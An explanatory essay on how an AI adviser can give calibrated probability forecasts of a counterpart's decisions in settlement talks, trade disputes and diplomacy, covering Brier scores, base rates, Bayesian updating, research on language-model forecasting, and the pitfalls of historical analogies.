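# How an AI adviser should present forecasts of what the other side will decide

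## What the adviser is asked, and how a forecast is put

Anyone who makes an offer, files a lawsuit or issues a threat needs some idea of how the other side will respond. People have long asked lawyers, brokers and diplomats, and they now also ask AI assistants, which are chat programs built on large language models that will answer almost any question. The counterpart is the person, firm or government whose decision the user wants to predict, and the forecast is the assistant's answer. As with weather forecasts, one can measure how good these forecasts are over many cases.

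The questions come from business negotiation, litigation and diplomacy. A buyer asks whether a supplier will cut its price by 8% in return for a two-year contract. A plaintiff asks whether the company being sued will pay $200,000 to settle. A trade ministry official asks how a foreign government will respond if the ministry raises its tariff on that country's steel.

Litigation has the best records of the three. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that every participant in a lawsuit already acts on a forecast: the plaintiff deciding whether to file, the defendant weighing an offer, the insurer setting money aside, and the outside investor pricing the claim. Most of them form these forecasts informally, case by case, and often badly. It is unclear whether AI has helped so far. Attorneys interviewed for Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat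 Driver' In Settlement Talks* complain that clients who consult AI arrive with unrealistic expectations and irrelevant case law, which makes cases harder to settle. Lawyers have an interest in saying so, since AI competes with their advice, but the complaint suggests that plaintiffs already ask AI such questions.

### Why a decision is harder to forecast than an event

Unlike tomorrow's weather, a counterpart's decision depends on who is asking for the forecast and what they plan to do about it. The counterpart also usually knows things that the forecaster does not.

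Economists call this private information. Daughety and Reinganum (2014), in *Settlement and Trial*, describe a situation in which one party knows something relevant that the other doesn't, checking it is difficult or expensive, and the informed party has a reason to conceal or misreport it. A defendant, for example, has read its own internal emails and knows how its main witness is likely to hold up, and it will not volunteer either fact to the plaintiff. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argued that governments likewise hold private information about their military capabilities and resolve and have an incentive to misrepresent both. This was one of two reasons he gave why rational leaders can end up in a war that a bargain would have prevented. The other is that a state may be unable to bind itself to keep the bargain. He noted that his analysis paralleled work on pretrial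 bargaining. A counterpart's announcements about what it will never accept are therefore an unusual kind of evidence for an adviser, because the counterpart chose them with the user in mind.

Reading more of the public file only partly makes up for this. Lera and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict, from the court record alone, whether a case would end in a win for the plaintiff, a loss or a settlement. It was right 61% of the time, against 45% for always guessing settlement. They compared it with a simpler version given only basic facts about each case. The richer information raised accuracy by up to nine percentage points in cases of low or middling difficulty, but did not raise it in the hardest ones. They cannot tell whether the law was unsettled in those hard cases or whether the parties knew things that never reached the record. The same uncertainty remains when an assistant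 has read a user's whole folder of documents.

Counterparts can still be predicted. Harvard Law School's *Negotiation Techniques*, a short guide drawn from negotiation research, reports that a negotiator's alternative if talks fail predicts their behavior better than their personality does, and that people's expectations of the other side are often plainly wrong. So a forecaster should spend less effort judging whether the opposing director is stubborn and more working out what the director's company faces if it refuses.

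In a lawsuit, a defendant who refuses to settle faces trial, and a classic model uses the expected cost of trial to predict which demands the defendant will accept. Bebchuk (1984), in *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information*, studied how unequal information affects settlement. As Daughety and Reinganum explain the model, the defendant knows how likely a court is to find it liable and the plaintiff does not. Suppose the claim is for 100,000 dollars and the defense would cost 10,000. A defendant who puts the chance of losing at 50% expects trial to cost 60,000 on average, and should pay any demand below that. A defendant with a damaging email in its files might put the chance at 70%, which raises the expected cost to 80,000. If the plaintiff demands 70,000, the defendant with the weaker case will pay and the other will go to trial. Because the plaintiff can't tell which defendant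 it faces, it can only estimate the chance that a demand will be accepted, and that chance falls as the demand rises.

The counterpart also learns something from the demand. In *Settlement*, an earlier survey of such models, Daughety (1997) stresses that moving second matters because the second side has seen what the first did. Both sides know this, so it affects the first move too. In one model that Daughety and Reinganum review, the plaintiff has private information about the size of the damages, and plaintiffs with larger losses ask for more. Defendants have to refuse large demands more often than small ones, because otherwise every plaintiff would inflate the figure. They therefore resist a high demand both because it would cost them more and because they suspect it is inflated.

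Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people bargain in groups of three with AI help, trading colored chips whose value to each player was private. They contrast this with the tasks researchers usually use to test people working with AI, such as medical diagnosis or credit scoring, where the person and the machine together estimate one right answer. In the chip game, every offer and reply revealed something about the player's valuations and changed what the other two should do next. A forecast of a counterpart's decision also depends on the user's own move, so an adviser needs the user's planned proposal to answer "How likely are they to accept?"

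### Probabilities, base rates and the Brier score

The adviser cannot see the other side's private information, so a flat yes or no would usually overstate what it knows. A probability forecast, such as a 40% chance that the defendant accepts, quantifies the uncertainty.

A single case can't show whether a 40% forecast was correct, since the forecast allows for both acceptance and refusal, but many cases can. The adviser is calibrated if defendants accept in about 40 of every 100 cases in which it said 40%, and in about 70 of every 100 in which it said 70%. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), researchers gave language models a prompt that defines calibration in much this way, as agreement between stated probabilities and how often outcomes occur. They also asked the models to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that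 don't.

The extra demand matters because an adviser can be calibrated just by quoting base rates, which are how often each outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases. Among the 102,721 American civil cases that Lera and colleagues sampled, the plaintiff lost 44%, won 22% and settled 34%. An adviser who gave every plaintiff those three figures would be calibrated, as long as new cases resembled the old ones. But the figures would be nearly useless to a plaintiff choosing between two demands, because the 34% covers settlements of any size at any stage of a case, not the chance that the defendant will accept a given sum by a given date.

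The Brier score rewards both qualities. For a single forecast, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 40% forecast of acceptance scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 if the defendant accepts and (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 if it refuses. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many forecasts, and lower is better. Someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25 whatever happens.

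The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters at the US Weather Bureau would hedge to protect their ratings, announcing something other than what they believed. His score removes the incentive to do so. Suppose an adviser believes the chance of acceptance is 40%. If it says 40%, its expected score is 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. Saying 60% to please a hopeful user worsens the expected score to 0.28, and saying acceptance is impossible worsens it to 0.40. Statisticians call a score a proper scoring rule if forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe.

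Brier's own example also shows the gap between calibration and skill. It rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have matched that frequency perfectly and scored 0.42, whereas the actual forecasts, which varied from one occasion to the next, scored 0.19. (Brier added up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his figures are double those of the formula above. On his scale the 40% forecast would score 0.72 or 0.32.)

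### From "what will they do?" to a question with an answer

Nobody can score the accuracy of an answer to "What will they do?" If the adviser says the defendant will probably "push back but stay open to a deal," almost any later event will seem to confirm the forecast.

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, written for a public forecasting website, recommend a test associated with the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A clairvoyant who could see the future should be able to say definitely whether the event in the question happened. The clairvoyant would have trouble with "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?", because modern states seldom declare war and prefer to speak of special operations. "Will they retaliate?" raises the same problem in a trade dispute, since people may disagree about whether a government that delays customs inspections for a month has retaliated.

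The first step is to list the decisions the counterpart could make. The list should cover everything that could happen, with no overlaps. For a settlement demand, it is enough to list accepting, refusing, making a counter-offer and letting the deadline pass without replying. A government can impose a tariff of its own and file a formal complaint in the same week, so it is simpler to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each measure.

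The question also needs a deadline and a rule for deciding what happened. People tend to give the rule too little thought. Metaculus asks question writers to define their terms, work through borderline cases beforehand, and name a source for the outcome, with a substitute in case that source disappears. It strongly discourages changing a question once forecasting has begun. Even court cases need this care. Lera and colleagues note that the official codes for how cases ended are frequently wrong, and they had to write their own definitions. They counted an ending as a settlement if the record identified it as one, and counted a dismissal that ended the case as a loss for the plaintiff. Under that rule, a case that the parties settled quietly and then dismissed, with no mention of a deal in the file, would presumably count as a loss even if the plaintiff was paid. Any rule will misclassify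 some cases, and it is better to know in advance which kinds.

For the plaintiff who wants 200,000 dollars, a usable version might read:

> If the user's lawyer sends a written demand for 200,000 dollars on June 1, will the defendant agree in writing, by 5 p.m. on June 30, to pay at least that amount to end the case? A counter-offer, a refusal or silence counts as no. The signed correspondence determines the outcome. If the user withdraws or changes the demand before the deadline, the forecast is void.

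Under this wording, a payment of 195,000 on June 29 counts as a "no", although the user may be very happy with it. If such near misses matter, the user should ask a second question about a settlement above, say, 180,000.

A model needs much the same information to make a forecast. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) gives the model the question, the criteria for settling it, the date of the forecast, a closing date and news from before the forecast date. It instructs the model to treat other people's predictions as evidence to weigh and, where information is missing, to widen its uncertainty and invent nothing. An assistant advising a plaintiff could follow both instructions unchanged, treating the user's account of the case as one of those predictions.

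When the user is choosing among several possible moves, the adviser should give a probability for each, such as the chance that the other side accepts 150,000 dollars and the chance that it accepts 200,000. Most forecasting competitions have no counterpart to this set of conditional forecasts. Only the forecast for the move the user makes can be checked against an outcome. Giving a forecast to someone who will act on it can also change what happens, and an adviser can't avoid this complication, which Metaculus tries to keep out of its questions.

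### A settlement dispute in numbers

Suppose the user is suing for 400,000 dollars. A trial would cost the user 60,000 in fees, win or lose, and the true chance of winning is 45%. If there is no settlement, the user can expect

0.45 × 400,000 − 60,000 = 120,000 dollars.

This 120,000 is the user's fallback value, the figure to compare any offer with. It is an average, since an actual trial would leave the user either 340,000 ahead or 60,000 behind. It excludes money already spent on the case, because that money is gone whether or not the parties settle.

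The user is considering three demands. For each one, the adviser gives the chance that the other side will accept. The expected value of making a demand is that chance times the value of the demand, plus the chance of refusal times the value of the fallback.

| Demand (dollars) | Chance of acceptance | Calculation | Expected value (dollars) | Chance of going to trial and losing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
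| 150,000 | 60% | 0.6 × 150,000 + 0.4 × 120,000 | 138,000 | 22% |
| 200,000 | 40% | 0.4 × 200,000 + 0.6 × 120,000 | 152,000 | 33% |
| 250,000 | 20% | 0.2 × 250,000 + 0.8 × 120,000 | 146,000 | 44% |

The best demand is 200,000, even though the defendant will more likely than not refuse it. All three beat going straight to trial.

Some systems predict only the most likely reply, without probabilities. *EpiAgent* (2026), a study of language models that bargain over products, prompts the model with its role, the history of offers, its current belief about the opponent and its proposed action, and has it predict the opponent's most likely response as a single message. This conditional forecast may be enough for a program about to make its next offer, but in the lawsuit it would mislead the user, who needs the probabilities too. The most likely reply there is yes to 150,000 and no to both 200,000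 and 250,000. A user who heard only that would conclude that 150,000 was the most the case could bring, and would give up 14,000 dollars in expected value.

The probabilities need to be accurate enough to identify the best demand. With the other figures fixed, 200,000 remains the best demand as long as its chance of acceptance is above 32.5%. If the true chance is 40%, an adviser who says 35% does no harm, but one who says 30% leads the user to choose the wrong demand.

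The arithmetic allows only one demand and assumes that any answer except yes leads to trial. It also assumes that the user cares only about the average sum, which economists call risk neutrality; Daughety notes that settlement models assume this whenever they count outcomes purely in money. The most questionable simplification is the fixed fallback value. If Bebchuk's model is roughly right, the defendants who refuse disproportionately have strong cases, so a refusal suggests that the user is less likely to win at trial. Suppose the user's chance of winning against a defendant who has turned down 200,000 is 40% instead of 45%. The fallback value drops to 100,000 and the expected value of the demand to 140,000. The other demands also lose value, possibly by different amounts, and because only 6,000 dollars separates the best two, their order could change. An adviser in a real case should explain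 this to the user. The example keeps the fallback value at 120,000 so that the sums are easy to follow.

### Forecast, recommendation and advocacy

"There is a 40% chance that they accept 200,000" is a forecast, while "Ask for 200,000" is a recommendation, which also depends on what the user wants, and no study of the defendant can reveal that. The last column of the table shows that a demand for 200,000 carries a 33% chance of ending in a lost trial and a 60,000-dollar bill, compared with 22% for a demand for 150,000. The adviser should give every user the same forecast, but a user whom that bill would bankrupt may sensibly give up some expected value and ask for less, while a large company with fifty such cases should not.

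If the adviser supplies only the recommendation, the user can at best guess at that adjustment. Developers' own rules point toward showing the forecast. In its published rules for model behavior (October 2025 version), OpenAI lists expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need for their own decisions among the ways to limit the damage from a model's mistakes. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Claude models should behave, Anthropic asks for calibrated confidence and respect for users' right to reach their own conclusions.

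There is some evidence against leaving the decision to people. In Zhu and colleagues' chip game, 44% of participants preferred an AI that recommended a move and let them decide, and only 19% preferred one that acted for them. But the groups' total gains rose significantly only when the AI could act alone, because people with an adviser often altered or ignored good suggestions. However, the game fixed in advance what each chip was worth to each player, so players who overrode the AI had no private reasons that it had missed. A plaintiff might have such reasons, such as dreading a trial or wanting a public verdict more than the money.

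Advocacy is what the user says to the counterpart. An assistant that has estimated a 45% chance of winning may then draft a demand letter, describing the claim as strong and emphasizing the defendant's worst documents. Anthropic applies its honesty rules only to sincere assertions, which the model puts forward as true, and not to performative ones, which both the model and the user know do not express the model's own view. A persuasive letter written at the user's request is performative. (Whether the assistant should help deceive the defendant, for instance by inventing a witness, is a separate question, which Anthropic treats as one of avoiding harm.) The forecast is sincere, and writing the letter should not change it. If the user reads the finished draft and asks how strong the case really is, the assistant should still say 45%.

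The letter can properly change the forecast chance of acceptance, because it is part of the user's move. A demand with the key documents attached may persuade a defendant who would have ignored a figure alone. If the adviser thinks so, it should give a separate chance of acceptance for each version of the letter.

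## Starting from base rates

In the settlement example, the 40% chance that the defendant would accept 200,000 dollars was an assumption. To estimate such a figure, an adviser can pick a reference class, which is a set of past cases that resemble the present one, and take the base rate in that class as its first estimate. It then adjusts that estimate for whatever is particular to this defendant.

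Suppose the user's law firm has a record of 200 contract disputes in which its client demanded about half the sum at stake, and the defendant agreed within a month in 80 of them. The base rate is then 40%.

Few users have such a record. Court files leave out negotiations, as Lera and colleagues note, so insurers and large law firms probably have the best counts of offers and replies. Even public outcomes are hard to count. In Lera and colleagues' sample, 34% of cases ended in settlement, while an earlier study of two federal districts, by Eisenberg and Lanvers, estimated about two-thirds. Lera and colleagues attribute the difference to quiet settlements, which their rule counts as losses. An adviser who relied on the 34% figure would tell plaintiffs that settlement is rarer than it is.

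### Adjusting for an angry email

Now suppose the defendant's director answers the user's first letter with an angry email. Most users would take this as a sign that the defendant will refuse. How much it should move the forecast depends on how much more often such emails come from parties who refuse than from parties who accept. Say that 60% of those who later refuse send one, and so do 50% of those who later accept. (People resent being sued, including people who end up paying.)

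Of 100 such defendants, 40 will accept and 60 will refuse. Twenty of the 40 send an angry email, and so do 36 of the 60. That makes 56 angry emails, of which 20 come from defendants who will accept:

(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.20 / 0.56 ≈ 36%.

The forecast falls by only four points. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which is shorter when written in odds. The odds of acceptance start at 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying them by 50/60 for the email, or 0.83, gives odds of 0.56, or a 36% chance. The multiplier, known as the likelihood ratio, measures how strong a piece of evidence is. If it is close to 1, the evidence should hardly change the forecast, however vivid it is. A dull request for the wording of a release might matter far more. If 30% of eventual accepters make that request and only 5% of refusers do, the ratio is 6 and the forecast rises from 40% to 80%.

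The 36% forecast is above the 32.5% threshold, so demanding 200,000 is still the user's best choice. Nobody has counted angry emails, so the adviser has to guess the 60% and the 50%, and it should check how much the result depends on them. With 65% and 45% instead, the forecast would be 32%, just below the threshold.

An adviser can also easily count the same evidence twice. If the director sends three angry emails in a week and the adviser multiplies the odds by 0.83 for each, the forecast drops to 28%. That would be right only if each email were new evidence, but the second and third mostly reflect the same anger as the first.

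The adviser should also take the absence of evidence into account. If an angry reply lowers the forecast, a civil one has to raise it, here to 20/44, or 45%. Out of 100 defendants, 56 would reply angrily, lowering the forecast to 36%, and 44 would reply civilly, raising it to 45%, so the average forecast is still the original 40%. If an adviser's forecasts fall after angry replies but stay the same after civil ones, we can tell it is making a mistake before we know what the defendants decide.

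### Base-rate neglect and the outside view

People tend to skip the first step. *CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive biases in language models, traces this finding to 1973 work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which showed that people predict by resemblance instead of from base rates. In their best-known experiment, participants read short personality sketches and estimated the chance that each man was an engineer. The experimenters told one group that the sketches came from a pool of 70 lawyers and 30 engineers, and told the other group the reverse. The two groups gave nearly the same answers. Even when a sketch gave no clue to the man's profession, both groups put the chance at about 50%. Without any sketch, they used the proportions in the pool correctly. Since a description with no useful information was enough to displace the base rate, an angry email, which carries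 at least a little, could do the same.

Later researchers qualified the result. Maya Bar-Hillel found in 1980 that whether people use a base rate depends largely on whether it seems relevant to the case. Jonathan Koehler argued in 1996 that people rarely ignore base rates altogether and that the laboratory problems had exaggerated the error. *CogBias* cites evidence that both people and language models do better with counts, such as "20 of the 56", than with percentages, which is a good reason for an adviser to explain its reasoning to the user in counts.

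Kahneman and Tversky also distinguished two ways of approaching a forecast. Someone taking the inside view works from the details of the case to imagine how it will unfold, while someone taking the outside view asks how similar cases ended. Kahneman's example was a team he belonged to, which expected to finish writing a school curriculum in about two years but took eight. He had asked a colleague with experience of such projects how other teams had fared, and learned that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The colleague had already known this when giving an estimate in line with everyone else's.

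The same error is easy to make in a lawsuit. The user has lived with the dispute for months and can describe every meeting, and all that detail goes into the prompt. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a training and testing environment for forecasting models, instructs the model to establish the base rate before considering the specifics, so that a vivid but unrepresentative story does not dominate the forecast. The model should then weigh each piece of evidence by whether it is an established fact, a plausible inference or a guess.

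### Do language models neglect base rates?

Models have mostly stopped making this error on textbook problems. *CogBias* cites a 2024 test in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models ten classic questions about beliefs, covering several biases. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two rationally, and its successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered all ten rationally. Current models are much stronger than either. But these puzzles have been in psychology textbooks for decades, so a model may recognize them without habitually using base rates.

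Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested something a little closer to an ordinary judgment. A man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and one as a nurse, and one of them has recently performed surgery. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimated the chance that this person was the doctor about as well as people did. But this is a weak test of base rates, because the models nearly always put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero, so the surgeon had to be the doctor whatever the base rate. Claude's answer also depended on the order of the questions. It was 100% every time if Claude had first estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, and typically 95% if that question came last. Both models also condemned a hypothetical person who reasoned the same way, more strongly than human participants did. An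 adviser with that habit might be reluctant to use a reference class that mentions sex or nationality, even when it is informative.

In real disputes the evidence arrives gradually, and models handle this worse. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs within a conversation. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that models moved in the right direction but still departed from the rule after being told to follow it. They also discounted weak later evidence that contradicted a strong early signal. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tested something like the averaging rule above, that nobody should be able to predict which way a forecaster's next update will go, and found that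 the first batch of data overwrote most of the models' prior belief.

Models may give too much weight to the first strong evidence they see, dropping their starting estimate for a new one that they then resist revising. That would explain why they cling to an early view in one of the last two results and abandon it in the other, but it is a guess from two very different tasks. If it is right, an assistant that reads the angry email first in the user's folder will abandon the 40% starting estimate and have trouble returning to it.

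Adding news can have the same effect. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) gave small open models 500 questions from forecasting platforms, 15% of which resolved yes. One model's average probability was 33% without news and 49% with it, and its Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250. Answering 15% every time would have scored 0.127. This comparison favors the base rate, because nobody knew the 15% until the questions had closed. But market prices scored 0.074, so it was possible to do better than the base rate by distinguishing between questions, and the models didn't learn to do this from the articles. Lu and Zhang suggest that the model treats any evidence on the topic as strong evidence. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) similarly found that small models did not consistently improve when they saw a question's whole news history instead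 of the latest item, apparently because they gave every item equal weight.

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) describes a model forecasting whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. Its initial estimate was a 12% probability, with the reasoning that such tariffs are extremely rare in peacetime. The paper presents this as a case of rumor overweighting, which means giving too much weight to reports of what a government might do. Anyone forecasting a foreign ministry's next move will find many such reports.

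Telling a model to use base rates helps only slightly. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 prompts with a plain one on 100 questions. Asking first for the historical frequency of similar events improved the Brier score by about 0.01, which was significant in the simpler of the two analyses but not in the main one. Asking for "Bayesian reasoning" worsened the score by 0.03. The forecasts under that prompt were also the furthest from 50%, which suggests that the models only appeared to update and ended up overconfident. All the models tested were from 2024.

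The best-supported remedy is to have the model calculate. Filbry and colleagues report that letting models reason and run code greatly improved their updating, even on problems that have no exact formula. So an assistant should write down the base rate and the likelihood ratios and let a program multiply them. The assistant still has to judge whether three emails are really one piece of evidence, because the program will multiply whatever ratios it is given.

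### What past lawsuits predict

Lera and colleagues used a similar procedure on a large scale. Their data covers 102,721 cases filed in 12 states between 1996 and 2022, with 835,190 filings and court orders. At each filing or order, the model estimated the probabilities of a win, a loss and a settlement from the record as of that day. They removed the document that recorded the outcome and everything filed on or after its date. They drew comparisons only from cases that had ended before the new one began, and they tested the model on the most recent fifth of the cases and trained it on the rest. Many earlier studies gave their models the facts as the court later found them, which no litigant has while deciding whether to settle.

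The model's five most informative inputs were all plaintiffs' win rates in similar past cases. To find those cases, the researchers converted the text of each record into a list of numbers, so that similar records got similar numbers, and looked up the 10, 50 and 1,000 closest earlier cases. The track records of the judge and the law firms added little beyond these win rates.

Still, the overall gain was modest. The full model was 61% accurate, 16 points better than always guessing settlement. The version with only basic facts, such as the court, the area of law, the type of party and the state of any motions, achieved 13 of those 16 points. Most of what one can predict about an ordinary lawsuit seems to follow from a few such facts.

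The model could predict a small group of cases with near certainty, which the average doesn't show. When it gave a plaintiff more than a 90% chance of winning, it was right 97% of the time, and when it was equally confident of a loss, it was right 95% of the time. About one document in twenty received a forecast this confident. In the middle of the range, the model was right about half the time. An assistant can therefore be justified in telling a plaintiff that a loss is almost certain, but if it expresses that much certainty in a third of cases, it is overconfident, as lawyers often are about their own cases.

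The full model's extra information was less useful in harder cases. In the easiest group, the full model and the basic one seldom disagreed, and when they did, the full model was right 90% of the time and the basic one 2%. In the hardest group, they disagreed on 45% of documents and were about equally likely to be right. Long cases were hard to predict from the first filing, and among cases of the same length, new filings did not on average make the forecast more certain, so a larger case file is not a reason for more confidence. Disputes with a company on either side, presumably a large part of what people ask assistants about, were harder to predict than those between individuals.

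The study also gives reason to doubt that a defendant with a hopeless case will settle. Only about a quarter of the documents in the most predictable group came from cases that settled, compared with more than half at low to moderate uncertainty and about a third in the most uncertain group. Lera and colleagues warn that part of this pattern follows from how they measured uncertainty. They also suggest, plausibly, that settlement is less common in the most predictable group because many defendants facing certain defeat never respond and lose by default.

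A base rate from one place does not always hold in another. When the researchers trained the model on some states and tested it on others, accuracy fell to 54%. The most common outcome also depends on what one counts. It was a loss for the plaintiff across all the cases (44%), but settlement across the documents in the test set (45%), because those cases are more recent, or because a long case contributes many documents, or both.

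### How often a government carries out its threats

Diplomatic decisions have no equivalent of a court docket, but people do count threats. Bloomberg Economics reviewed 49 tariff threats or new trade investigations by the Trump administration between the November 2024 election and late January 2026. The president followed through about a quarter of the time, and about 43% of the threats had either been dropped or not yet taken effect (Treasury & Risk, 2026). For a trade ministry that has just received such a threat, 25% is a better starting point than taking the threat at face value or relying on the investors' joke that "Trump Always Chickens Out". It is also better than an impression from the news. For example, *These Trump tariff threats never materialized in 2025* (Grantham-Philips, 2025) reports that many threats turned into import taxes and others did not, but it gives no number to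 start from.

An assistant searching for more evidence might also find the South China Morning Post's *Donald Trump carries out only 1 in 4 tariff threats*. The article reports the same Bloomberg count, so it should not change the forecast.

The 25% needs some care because the count mixes threats with investigations and includes threats only days old, which the president had hardly had time to carry out. Most important for the ministry, some threats ended because the president declared a win. If the target had conceded something, the withdrawal is weak evidence of what he would have done had it refused. A ministry that is thinking of refusing needs the follow-through rate among targets that refused, which could be a good deal higher than 25%. It could also be lower, since NDTV's *Donald Trump Has Threatened To Impose More Tariffs Than He Actually Has* describes several retreats that came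 after the target threatened to retaliate or the markets fell. For example, after China blocked exports of rare earths, the president dropped most of the triple-digit tariff on its goods.

Follow-through rates differ for narrower classes of threat. Bloomberg's economists found that Trump tended to walk back the most attention-grabbing threats, such as those that would have drastically raised the average US tariff. NDTV's article adds that he had hardly been able to use "secondary" tariffs, which punish a country for trading with a third one, though he had threatened them over Iran, Venezuela and Russia. Follow-through can also be measured by size. *IEEPA Tariffs Are Down from April Threats* (York and Kraschel, 2025) reports that the tariffs Trump announced under an emergency powers law would have added 23.2 percentage points to the average US tariff rate as first proposed. By mid-November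 2025 they were adding 10.8, a little under half. A government that expects "about a quarter" of the threats to come true may therefore still face about half of the proposed increase.

The Tax Foundation, the research group that published York and Kraschel's figures, reports that a court ruling has since made the emergency tariffs illegal, leaving the administration with narrower powers, one of which lapses after 150 days. The count ends in January 2026, when the president still had the broader power. It remains the best published starting point, but the adviser should say when it ended and what has changed since.

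### Every case belongs to several classes

The main objection to starting from base rates is that the same event can be classed in several ways, each with a different frequency, as the tariff figures illustrate. A threat to tax European goods over Greenland is a tariff threat, a threat against an ally, a very large threat, and a threat made in an election year. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named this the problem of the reference class in 1949. If the adviser can choose the class, it can get almost any number, and the base rate is then no more objective than a hunch.

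*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that it isn't really a problem if different groupings of cases give different probabilities. If a forecaster gives every case in a group the same probability and wants the forecasts to add up to the number of times the event happened, that probability has to equal the event's frequency in the group. If 80 of 200 demands were accepted, each forecast must be 0.40. The number from a different grouping is equally legitimate, because forecasters construct probabilities and no case has a single true one. That may be right as philosophy, but the user still has to decide what to demand.

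The adviser can report the spread across reference classes. If one sensible class gives a 35% chance of acceptance and another gives 50%, the user should ask for 200,000 either way, because both figures are above the 32.5% threshold (holding the chances for the other demands fixed). If the classes give 25% and 50%, the adviser should tell the user that the choice of demand depends on which past cases one thinks are comparable.

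The alternative is to weight the classes. Suppose the user's lawyer discovers that this particular defendant has faced ten similar demands before and accepted two. Ten cases are too few to rely on alone and too relevant to ignore. A common solution is to treat the broad class as if it were worth a fixed number of cases, say 20, and add the defendant's own record to it:

(20 × 0.40 + 2) / (20 + 10) = 10/30 ≈ 33%.

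The weight of 20 cases reflects how alike defendants are. If they all behave in much the same way, the broad class should get more weight, and a weight of 50 cases gives a forecast of 37%. If each has its own settled habits, the broad class should get less, and a weight of 10 cases gives a forecast of 30%, which is low enough to change the best demand. A firm with enough closed files can try different weights on old cases and keep the one with the best Brier score. Lera and colleagues' model similarly uses past outcomes to learn how much weight to give the win rates from the nearest 10, 50 and 1,000 cases. This does much to solve Reichenbach's problem in litigation, because the past cases constrain the choice of class. Asking a language model to consider several reference classes does not provide that constraint, and the prompt that asked for this in Schoenegger and colleagues' test made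 no significant difference.

Learning the weights takes thousands of resolved cases. A trade ministry has only 49 threats from one president, many of which relied on a law that no longer supports them. Any weighting based on so few cases is mostly judgment, and if the ministry narrows the class to three or four similar threats, it is reasoning from named precedents. Its adviser does better to give a range and the reason for each end: about 25% if this threat is like the others, less if it is one of the very large ones, and possibly more if the ministry intends to concede nothing.

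## Analogies, game theory and role-play as ways to predict a decision

A trade ministry that narrows its reference class to three or four tariff threats is reasoning by analogy, and it will tend to rely on the threat it remembers best. That may be the one against China. Since the president largely backed down after China's rare-earth ban, officials elsewhere could conclude that retaliation works. But few of them represent a country whose exports American factories can't replace. The cases look alike because each government received a threat and considered making one in return. They may differ in what the president would lose by going ahead, which matters more for predicting his decision.

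### How one precedent misleads

President Lyndon Johnson reasoned by analogy when he was deciding whether to intervene in Vietnam on a large scale. *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) quotes a note he wrote to himself: "To give in = another Munich. If not here—then Thailand." At Munich in 1938, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia, and war followed a year later. Johnson was predicting that if the United States gave way in Vietnam, the communists would decide to move on to Thailand.

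Johnson's generation could hardly forget Munich, but that did not make it similar to Vietnam. Munich also doesn't show that firmness would have prevented the war. Khong points out that this is an unproven assumption, since Chamberlain conceded and Britain never tried standing firm. When a concession satisfies the other side, the dispute ends and people stop talking about it. Someone who searches their memory for concessions will therefore find mostly the disastrous ones, and will overestimate how often giving way invites another demand.

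Washington did consider a precedent that pointed the other way. France had fought the Vietnamese communists for seven years and given up in 1954. McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, compared the two wars in a June 1965 memo, *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965*, and judged the similarities superficial. He wrote that France was a colonial power with unstable governments and an unpopular war, whereas the United States was answering a call for help and 62% of Americans approved of the president's handling of the crisis. These differences mostly concern France and the United States, while the opponent was largely the same in both wars. By the memo's own figures, about 350,000 Viet Minh fighters had withstood a French-led force of 470,000 and left it with no prospect of victory. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 2c*, from the Defense Department's internal history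 of the war, suggests that officials expected Hanoi to respond predictably to measured doses of force and seriously underestimated its commitment to winning.

Korea was another precedent. *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson* warned that American escalation would at some point bring China into the war, that nobody knew where that point was, and that the United States had misjudged it in Korea. This is a better use of a precedent because it made the forecast less certain instead of settling it.

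We can easily judge Johnson unfairly because we know how his war ended, just as he knew what followed Munich. Khong notes that American leaders also invoked Munich when they decided to fight in Korea in 1950, and a review in The New York Review of Books of Richard Neustadt and Ernest May's book on the uses of history describes President Truman's decision to send troops there as now generally applauded. Khong also reports that specialists find historical analogies have tended to mislead policymakers. They may be right, but they probably study disastrous wars more than crises that ended well, so their own sample may be skewed.

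In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked 42 political science students how to resolve an invented international crisis. Irrelevant similarities to historical events in the description influenced their recommendations. Football coaches and sportswriters likewise rated invented players higher when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional.

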